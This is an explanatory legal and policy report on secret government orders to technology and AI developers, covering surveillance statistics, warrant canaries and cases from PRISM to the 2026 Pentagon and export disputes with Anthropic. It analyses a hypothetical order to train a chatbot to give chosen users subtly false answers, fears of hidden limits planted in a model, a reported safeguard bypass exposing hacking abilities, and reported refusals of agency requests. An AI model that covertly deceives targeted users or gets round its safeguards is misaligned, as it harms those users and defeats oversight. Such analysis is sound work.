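Suppose the National Security Agency suspects a man in Istanbul of buying parts for a missile programme. He discusses the work with an American chatbot, and the agency wants the chatbot's developer to send it copies of his conversations every day. The developer received a Section 702 directive before the law lapsed in June 2026, and the directive is still in force.

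The developer could cite the 2022 ruling and ask the court to examine its chatbot separately from its other products. But the broader 2024 definition would probably defeat any argument that Section 702 doesn't cover a chatbot. Even if that argument succeeded, the government could turn to Title I.

The developer might next object that the copying violates the man's rights. The Yahoo ruling suggests it could raise this objection but would lose, especially since the man is a foreigner abroad and the Yahoo court upheld directives that could cover even Americans overseas. The developer also could not easily object to the work involved, because it already stores conversations, and sending a copy of one account resembles leasing a telephone line more than building a new operating system. It would have a better argument if it had designed the service so that it could not read the stored conversations.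 The commentator Marcy Wheeler, in emptywheel's *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*, infers that the company in the 2022 case may have won because it could not access encrypted data. Even then, the Lavabit case suggests the government might ask for the keys.

If the developer kept refusing, the government could threaten it with the same kind of fine Yahoo faced. The secrecy rules would also be hard to overturn, because the man would presumably stop using the chatbot if he found out. The government has the stronger precedent at nearly every step, and a well-advised developer would probably comply.

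### An order to give certain users altered answers

Now suppose the agency wants to slow the missile programme, and asks for an order making the developer train its model to give the man and forty of his colleagues subtly wrong answers about metallurgy while answering everyone else correctly. This is a better test of the law than an order to mislead voters, because the purpose is sympathetic.

The government would first need a legal power to rely on. The Yahoo precedent upheld the collection of information, and giving false answers about metallurgy doesn't collect any. Under *New York Telephone*, a court can order a company to help with something the court already has authority to supervise, such as a search or a wiretap. The government could try to connect the sabotage to surveillance by claiming that the engineers' follow-up questions would reveal what they were building. A judge might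 accept that argument for one carefully chosen question, but would be unlikely to accept it for months of bad advice. The Defense Production Act avoids this problem because it isn't a surveillance law, but no court has decided in a published ruling whether the government can use it to force a company to retrain a model.

If the government found a plausible legal power, some past rulings would help it. *New York Telephone* establishes that a court can compel an unwilling company to help even if the company has done nothing wrong. In the San Bernardino case, a judge ordered Apple to write new software, although she issued the order before hearing from Apple and it never became a precedent. The Twitter ruling suggests that judges would take secret evidence about the missile programme very seriously. The government could also point out that undercover agents routinely and lawfully lie to suspects.

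The developer would have good replies. The telephone company in 1977 gave slight help of a kind it already used in its own business, whereas a developer doesn't normally train its model to mislead customers. Training one to do so might also take far more work than Apple estimated for its task, since the engineers would have to check that the false answers didn't reach other users. Under Orenstein's reasoning, the government would need some sign that Congress meant to allow this, and Contreras refused to stretch a statute even for critical intelligence. The car case helps the developer somewhat, because wrong answers defeat the purpose of a service people use for accurate information. But the government could answer that the chatbot was still running, and that the judges in that case had ruled out only a complete shutdown.

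The free speech objection is also stronger here than it was for Apple. Apple's software would not have told the phone's owner anything, but an altered model would give specific people a message that the government chose and the company knew was false. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a web designer create messages she disagreed with. A court could still decide, as Conway nearly did, that a chatbot's words are not speech. The developer could then try to assert its users' right to receive information. Foreign engineers abroad would have little claim to First Amendment protection, but Americans who received the false answers by mistake would have a much stronger claim.

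In all of these cases, the government wanted information that the suspects had created themselves, and the lines, keys and software were means of getting it. The rulings therefore don't settle whether the government can make a company deceive its own customers through the product they are paying for, and no published decision considers that question. The developer has the better argument, and the government would probably lose in an ordinary court if the developer fought. The outcome in a secret court is harder to predict, and a developer that complied without fighting would not get a ruling.

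### Disputes that never become public rulings

Courts have had few chances to rule on national security letters. Newman estimated that there were three challenges in more than two decades. Another provider received three letters with gags of unlimited length, complied, and asked for court review only in 2018, then lost, according to Justia's *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022). The government can also use a victory to discourage other challenges. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from the Yahoo case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*.

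Users and outside researchers can rarely bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Somebody who suspected a chatbot of giving them altered answers would face a similar obstacle, because the gag order would keep secret the evidence they needed to bring a case.

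The government also has some control over which disputes produce a precedent. It dropped both Apple cases and its appeal over CREDO's gags before a higher court could rule. It had an innocent reason for at least the Apple withdrawals, because investigators no longer needed the company's help. Still, the withdrawals left the hardest questions about forced technical work without an appellate ruling.

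Court rulings can stay hidden for years. The Court of Review published an edited version of its Yahoo opinion in January 2009, but Yahoo's name remained classified until June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance programme. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages in 2014 and a further set in 2016, eight years after it lost. An AI developer could be fighting a similar case now, and its users might not learn of it until the 2030s.

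A published opinion may not reveal what the judges allowed. Nobody outside the 2022 case knows for certain what the company's service did, so lawyers can only guess how closely a chatbot resembles it. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* describes a "highly sensitive technique" that the FISA Court approved after an independent lawyer had argued about it and the government had tightened its rules. The technique is still classified, so a developer's lawyers would not know whether it is unrelated to AI or is the closest precedent for changing a company's product.

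## What official statistics and company reports reveal

US law requires the government to publish yearly totals of its national security demands and lets companies publish rough totals of the demands they receive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the official figures for 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* in April 2026.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
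|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FISA orders that require probable cause | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders (estimate) | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| National security letters | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |
| Requests within those letters | 32,946 | 37,267 | 29,203 |

The number of Section 702 targets rose by about 20% in 2025, and it has risen every year except 2020 since ODNI began publishing it. The number of national security letters fell by 18% in 2025, after staying close to 11,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2024 lists 10,941 letters for 2022. None of these totals shows how many demands went to AI developers.

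### How the government counts

Agencies could start collecting chatbot conversations from thousands of existing Section 702 targets without changing the published number of targets. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power. Agencies count each phone number or email address as a separate target until they learn that two of them belong to the same user, and then they count that user once. If the National Security Agency already reads a missile engineer's email, learns that he also uses a chatbot and starts collecting his chats, the total stays the same.

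The rise in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. Part of it may come from the first certification on drug trafficking, which the FISA Court approved in April 2025. ODNI says yearly changes can have many causes, including world events and changes in the services companies offer.

The 278 probable-cause orders are mostly for surveillance and searches under Titles I and III, with a few for Americans abroad. ODNI counts each renewal as a new order, so a 90-day order that the court renews three times counts as four. It doesn't count amendments, so the total would stay the same if a judge amended an order to add a suspect's newly discovered chatbot account.

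A national security letter that asks a company about three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the 2025 requests concerned about 7,500 people, though the FBI may count somebody twice if two letters spell the name differently. The figure also covers letters to banks and credit bureaus, so outsiders can't tell how many letters went to online services.

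The official statistics lack detail because section 1873 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires nationwide totals of orders, targets and letters but does not require a breakdown by company. The government could publish more, but it opposed the release of exact company figures in the Twitter case.

The law doesn't require a breakdown by type of help. ODNI notes that the FISA Court can order providers "and others" to give technical assistance, but counts only the orders that grant or deny the government's applications. A wiretap order would therefore add one to the total whether or not the court also told a developer to do unusual engineering work to support it.

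### Why the number of orders is a poor guide

A few orders can cover a great deal of data. In 2025 the FISA Court issued three orders for business records, down from eight the year before. But the records the FBI collected contained 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from 63,260, a count that includes everyone who had been in contact with a target. The contrast is more extreme under Section 702, where the court issued only three orders in 2025, one of them a refusal, and there were 349,823 targets.

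The total also doesn't show which orders were important. In January 2025 the FISA Court rejected an FBI application involving a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each of the places it wanted to monitor. This refusal is one of the 278 orders in the statistics. The public learned that it was unusual from the court's opinion, which officials published in July under a separate law that requires them to review significant opinions for release.

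Counts of rare events may be more useful than the totals. Since 2024, U.S. law has required the federal courts' administrative office to report how often the FISA Court uses its contempt powers and to describe each use. If the court punished an AI developer for refusing an order, the count would rise from zero to one, although officials could censor the description. The office must also name the outside experts whom the court appoints, often because a case raises a new legal question. Several appointments in one year might suggest that the government was trying something new, but would not reveal what.

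Targets of FISA surveillance seldom learn of it from a prosecution. In 2025, the government gave notice in six criminal cases that it intended to use information from FISA surveillance or searches. None of the notices in the past three years involved Section 702.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish exact numbers for ordinary legal requests, most of which come from police and prosecutors.

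| Developer and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The latest figures for data requests on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page are about eleven times those for late 2024. Investigators have evidently learned that chatbot logs are useful. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content.

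Intelligence agencies may also have become more interested, but the published figures are too coarse to show it. OpenAI reported 0–249 national security demands for the second half of 2025. If such demands had also grown elevenfold, from 20 to 220, the company would have reported the same range both times.

Anthropic reported 0–99 national security demands for 2024, the same range as for 2023. It publishes this figure after a one-year delay, so the 2025 range can't appear before the end of December 2026. When Anthropic updated its transparency page in July 2026, the newest report on government requests was still the one for late 2025. Its latest national security figure therefore covers a period that ended almost two years ago.

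The older technology companies have longer records, but their figures combine many products, so a reader can't separate Google's Gemini chatbot from Gmail. Google received 0–499 FISA requests for content in the second half of 2023, covering 118,000–118,499 accounts, up from 2,000–2,499 accounts in the first half of 2009. The number of accounts is a much better measure of scale than the number of requests, because the range for Google's requests has barely changed since 2009. Apple reported 500–999 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2025, covering 75,500–75,999 accounts.

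Microsoft also runs AI models for business customers on its Azure cloud. In the second half of 2025, it received 190 law enforcement requests about enterprise customers, and it says it disclosed no content those customers kept on Azure. This offers only limited reassurance to developers that rent Azure servers, because the statement doesn't cover national security orders, which Microsoft reports separately, in ranges.

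Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows how common gag orders are outside intelligence work. Meta received 81,064 US government requests in the first half of 2025, and 77.3% of them came with an order not to tell the user. Users therefore can't infer much from not having been notified.

xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to publish comparable counts for their chatbots. US law doesn't require them to, since the statute on company reports only says what a company "may" disclose. For the Chinese developers, the state secrets rules are a further deterrent.

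### Reporting bands and delays

Section 1874 of title 50, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives companies under a gag four formats for publicly reporting the government demands they receive. Each format also lets them report how many accounts or other customer identifiers the government targeted, in bands of the same width as those for the number of demands.

| Width of band | What the company can count separately | Period and delay |
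|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, FISA demands for content, and several types of FISA demand for other data | Half-yearly, with FISA figures at least 180 days late |
| 500 | Letters, FISA demands for content, and FISA demands for other data | Half-yearly, with FISA figures at least 180 days late |
| 250 | Nothing, since it must combine all demands | The previous 180 days |
| 100 | Nothing, since it must combine all demands | One year, at least a year late |

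A company has to choose between reporting national security demands in narrow numerical bands and separating them by type. OpenAI reports in bands of 250 and Anthropic in bands of 100, so readers can't tell whether the demands were national security letters asking for a name or FISA orders for months of conversations. Google and Apple use bands of 500, a format that separates the two.

The 500 and 1,000 formats also require a company to leave its first FISA order for a new product or service out of its figures for 540 days. For example, if Google received its first order for a new AI product on 1 January 2025, it could not count the order until 25 June 2026. The delay doesn't apply to an "enhancement" or "iteration" of an existing public product, so lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot inside a search engine is new. The 250 and 100 formats have no such rule, so the delay doesn't affect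 OpenAI's and Anthropic's current reports.

Reporting in bands can hide large differences in the demands developers receive. Three hypothetical developers using OpenAI's format would all report 0–249 demands and 0–249 accounts in the following case. The first received no demands. The second received 200 national security letters, each asking for one customer's name. The third received 199 similar letters and one FISA order, which made it route a suspect's account to a modified model.

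Exact figures would distinguish the first developer from the others, but the second and third would both report 200 demands. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, so even a victory would not have helped outsiders notice the modified model. For outsiders to notice it, the law would have to let companies say what kind of help they gave.

A developer that has received no demands could probably say so, because section 1874 applies to companies under a nondisclosure requirement and it isn't under one. But if it printed "zero" in one report and "0–249" in the next, readers would guess that its first demand had arrived. A cautious company might use the range from the start to avoid this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges are therefore not evidence that either has received a demand.

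The lower end of a reported range can rise after a gag is lifted. BetaNews' *Google's latest transparency report reveals the futility of transparency reports* described how Google changed one figure for 2015 from 0–499 letters to 1–499 after the FBI lifted a gag. In a later report, the range for the second half of that year was 12–499. Google also publishes letters once it is free to do so. In August 2024, the FBI lifted the gags on two letters to Google, one from January 2024 and one from April 2011.

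Section 1874 also allows the government and a company to agree on a different form of publication. A developer could use this provision to ask for permission to say that it had never received an order to change a model. The government can refuse, and the developer might not be allowed to discuss the refusal.

### What the counts can establish

According to the range OpenAI reported, national security demands affected fewer than 250 of its accounts in the second half of 2025. If the report is accurate, US agencies were not using these powers to collect ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI on anything near the scale of their data collection from Google. Anthropic's figures put the maximum for 2024 at 99 accounts.

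These limits apply only to demands made to the developer. An agency could also have obtained conversations from a cloud host, from a business that runs an app on the model, or by hacking the user's computer. The limits help little in detecting a changed model, because an order aimed at one account might lead the developer to alter a model that millions of people use.

The counts can show trends if the numbers are large enough or the bands narrow enough. Google's figures show that FISA surveillance of its users grew greatly over 14 years. ODNI's next report, due in April 2027, should give the first official indication of how the lapse of Section 702 affected the number of targets. Neither source can show why an agency wanted the data or whether it used the data properly.

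None of these figures include orders under the Defense Production Act, such as a rated order for priority access to a model, because ODNI's statistics cover FISA and national security letters, and the developers' reports cover requests for user data. The Act doesn't impose a general gag, so a developer could report how many rated orders it had received, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for late 2025 don't include this count. There is no published count of demands under China's National Intelligence Law either.

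### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get around these limits with a warrant canary, a regular statement that the company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer what happened. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

The legal theory is that a gag order can stop a company from speaking, but the First Amendment would not let the government force it to keep publishing a false statement. The government could answer that removing the statement when an order arrives is another way of disclosing the order. No US court has published a ruling on this question. Twitter failed to win the right to print "zero", which is a bad sign for companies that have already received some demands. Australia addressed the problem with a 2015 statute that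 made it a crime to reveal whether or not a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists.

Canaries have a mixed record. In its first transparency report, in 2013, Apple said it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the bulk collection of phone records. Later reports omitted the sentence. Apple might have received an order, or it might have changed the wording because of reporting rules the government had introduced in the meantime. Reddit dropped a broader canary in 2016. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users he had been advised not to say anything either way.

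The clearest example of a warrant canary correctly signalling a secret order comes from Riseup, a small email provider for activists. Riseup failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and users noticed. In February 2017 it explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion scheme and one about ransomware. Both concerned ordinary crime, though many users had feared political surveillance.

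Warrant canaries also produce false alarms. EFF and several partners tracked dozens of canaries on a website, Canary Watch, but stopped after about a year. Companies changed the wording, moved the page or published late for reasons unrelated to secret orders, and outsiders couldn't tell which changes mattered.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's report for late 2025 contains a warrant canary. A developer that has already received a national security letter can't truthfully publish a general canary, but it could still state that no government has ever ordered it to change a model's behaviour. This narrower statement would cover the kind of demand that the reporting bands reveal least well. The developer would have to accept the legal risk of withdrawing the statement, and the warning would work only once. It could also fail if only a small team with security clearances knew about the order,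 because the company's communications staff might go on publishing the statement in good faith.

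## What documented cases show about how such orders come to light

Leaked or published details of a few cases reveal much more about what particular companies had to do than official counts, which reveal almost nothing. The best-documented secret orders went to email and cloud companies. Two confrontations between the AI developer Anthropic and the US government became public quickly, but no known gag covered either.

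### PRISM

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published slides from a classified National Security Agency presentation. Edward Snowden, who worked for one of the agency's contractors, had copied them. The slides described PRISM, a programme that collected emails, chats and stored files from nine American internet companies. Microsoft had joined in September 2007 and Apple, the most recent, in October 2012.

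PRISM compelled companies to help through secret directives under the Protect America Act and later Section 702, so no company could tell its users. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the surveillance, but classification rules stopped them from describing it in public. PRISM stayed secret for almost six years, until a contractor gave journalists documents about it.

The slides were not entirely reliable. One described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, which suggested that the agency could browse them at will. The companies denied this, and officials later described a process in which companies answered demands about particular accounts. The slides also dated Yahoo's participation to March 2008, when Yahoo was still fighting its directives in court.

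The heads of Google and Facebook both said they had never heard of PRISM, which was confusing because both companies were on the agency's list. Their denials were probably true, because PRISM was the government's internal name. The chief executive of an AI developer could likewise sincerely deny knowing of a programme whose name only the agency used.

After the leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded in 2014 that the core of the Section 702 programme was lawful and that it had helped the government uncover terrorist plots.

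### Yahoo's email scanner

In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for characters specified by US intelligence officials. Yahoo had to check everyone's mail for matches, whereas under PRISM the government named the accounts it wanted.

The government's demand to Yahoo may have had a conventional purpose. According to the New York Times, the government was looking for a digital signature that a state-backed terrorist group used, and Yahoo adapted its existing filter for spam and child abuse images to find it. An AI developer could similarly adapt its misuse-scanning software. Press accounts disagreed about whether the government had used an individual FISA Court order or a Section 702 directive.

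Reuters' sources said Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its top lawyer had told the email engineers to write the program without involving the security team. The security team found it within weeks, in May 2015, and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo's head of security, Alex Stamos, left the following month. The public learned of the program 17 months after its discovery, when three former employees and a fourth person who knew about the events spoke to Reuters.

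Yahoo called the report misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". The present tense left open whether the scanning had existed in 2015. Two weeks later, Yahoo asked the director of national intelligence to declassify the order, if there was one.

The Yahoo case is the closest known American precedent for secretly ordering a developer to change a model, because Yahoo altered its own product and its customers could not tell. One important difference is that Yahoo's scanner copied messages without changing them, whereas a changed model could give its users different answers.

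### Britain's notice to Apple

British law provides for technical capability notices, which Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers. Officials need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

The Home Secretary reportedly served such a notice on Apple in January 2025. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a valid warrant. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable" and applied to users worldwide.

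The Washington Post broke the story on 7 February 2025, citing a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the US government on encryption, among others. Later that month, Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. It did not say why, and The Record noted that the law would have prohibited it from confirming that a notice was the reason. Without the leak, British users would have had to guess why they had lost the feature.

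The US government may not have known either. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote that she had been unaware of the matter before the press reports, even though one of America's closest allies had secretly ordered an American company to weaken a product that Americans used. An AI developer with customers in many countries could receive a similar order from any of those countries.

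Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal not to reveal even that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges said this would be "a truly extraordinary step". They also refused to keep the parties' names secret, although the law required them to give considerable weight to the government's view of the danger.

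The government then reportedly replaced the notice with one that covered only British users. On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple filed a second complaint in 2026.

Officials still refused to confirm that any notice existed. After a freedom of information request, the information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office did not have to say whether it held the information. Privacy International, a campaign group with its own case against the government, had to argue on the basis of "assumed facts". Its legal director complained of being "forced to sustain the fiction that the order does not exist", according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene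 in Apple legal action*.

On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quoted the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The judges had also noticed that newspapers were citing government sources. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised those briefings, so official confirmation would tell hostile actors little new.

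The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

The government argues that privacy should not put terrorists and child abusers beyond the reach of the law. A judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and it sees no reason to treat online storage differently. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apple had lawfully helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That description is fair for ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple holds, but for accounts with the stronger protection, Apple would have to regain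 an ability it had deliberately given up. Apple disputes whether the law lets ministers regulate the security features it offers, and it says it will never build a backdoor.

The tribunal's ruling would be little help to a company whose notice had never leaked. The judges confirmed the notice largely because so many people already knew about it, and the government could make a much stronger case for protecting a notice that was still secret. According to Martin, the tribunal had also pointed out that the government can withdraw or settle a case instead of confirming that a notice exists.

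### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts, which would have removed both prohibitions.

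Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, although it is unsettled whether the Act allows that.

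Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

The Pentagon is not known to have issued an order under the Defense Production Act. But Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department found a replacement, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. The government was calling the company a security risk while demanding that it keep supplying the military.

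Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on how the military fights, and that a software supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

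As examples, Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that might stop working while its maker considers an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

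Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It also disputed the examples. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation in question. Anthropic also presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon deployed it, and the government did not rebut this.

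### The litigation over the designation

The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon used two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. She noted that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur.

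The appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the risk of interfering with the military during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

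On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key terms when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

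Lin has the stronger argument about motive. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract, which would be a strange message to send to a company suspected of sabotage. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, but that does not fully answer Katsas, who was worried about the model's design. A developer could in principle train in a hidden limit before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would fail to find such a limit.

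The Pentagon fears that a developer might change its model without telling the government, which is the reverse of a government secretly ordering a change. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon cannot trust its own tests to find a developer's change, a member of the public with a chatbot account is even less likely to find one that the government ordered.

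The lawsuits also exposed facts that Anthropic could not have published by itself. The government had to produce the internal papers behind the designation, some of which Anthropic had not seen before it sued. The record also shows that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk score that Claude Gov gave each one. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing, so it might never have learned of a violation.

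### The export directive of June 2026

The US government can also give a company private instructions under the export control laws. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter, without first publishing a rule, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity, such as selling to a certain customer. This is called an is-informed letter because the duty begins when the department informs the company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends these letters to American firms that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It keeps the letters private, and they often precede public restrictions.

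The letters do not usually bar the company from disclosing them. In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia told investors about a new licence requirement for sales to China and Russia five days after the government informed it. Securities law often requires listed companies to disclose events that affect their business, so an order can become public even if the government has not announced it. Companies would not have to disclose an order too minor to matter to investors, such as a letter about one small customer.

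On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Export law can apply inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and announced the directive that evening.

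The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security said Commerce had most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which it issues "is-informed" letters. It called the order's breadth unprecedented, because such letters normally concern specific customers and activities, whereas this one covered nearly everyone in the world.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said that the letter gave no specific details, but that officials had told it about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fable was built on Mythos, and the safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from reaching Mythos's powerful hacking abilities. If the safeguards could fail, foreign criminals and intelligence services might get those abilities by opening an account. Officials would then have had reason to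 act quickly, and publishing the details could have taught others the method.

Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company's press releases keep presenting its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

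Anthropic replied that the method would unlock the hacking abilities in only one instance. It believed that the same method worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected that the administration was continuing its campaign against the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

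Outsiders could not settle this because they could not read the letter and had only one side's account of it. The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

Anthropic would have found it very hard to keep this order secret, because hundreds of millions of people had access to the model and would have asked where it had gone. If Commerce had instead told Anthropic to refuse a licence-free sale to one foreign company, perhaps only that company would have noticed, and it might have assumed the refusal was a business decision.

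### The request to OpenAI

In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI cooperated. There is no known order.

OpenAI may simply have agreed that a limited release was sensible. The president had just set up the voluntary early-access scheme, and a developer could reasonably want the security agencies' advice. OpenAI could also see how the government had treated Anthropic since February, so it may have expected trouble if it refused. The government may also have sent a letter that neither side has published, though there is no evidence of one.

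Customers would have seen the same limited release in all these circumstances. Anthropic wanted the models back, so it had a reason to publicise its directive. A developer that agrees with a request, or wants to stay on good terms with officials, has much less reason to explain how the government made the request.

### How each case became public

The table gives the time between the order or demand and its first public disclosure.

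| Case | Power used | Demand | Disclosure barred? | How it became public | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Protect America Act, then Section 702 | Targets' messages and files | Yes | A contractor leaked documents | 8 months for Apple, almost 6 years for Microsoft |
| Yahoo's scanner | FISA, exact provision disputed | Search all incoming email | Yes | Former employees and another source told Reuters | About 18 months |
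| Apple's notice | UK Investigatory Powers Act | Keep the ability to read protected iCloud data | Yes | Sources told the Washington Post | Weeks, with official confirmation 21 months later |
| Pentagon ultimatum | Threat to use the Defense Production Act or a supply-chain designation | Access without the developer's usage limits | No | Press reports and Anthropic's public refusal | Two days at most |
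| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement laws | Exclusion from defence work, after up to six months of continued service | No | Hegseth announced it online | Same day |
| Fable and Mythos directive | Export controls, probably an is-informed letter | Withhold two models from foreign nationals | No known bar | Anthropic announced it | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 request | None known | Limit a model's release | No known bar | Press reports | Weeks at most |

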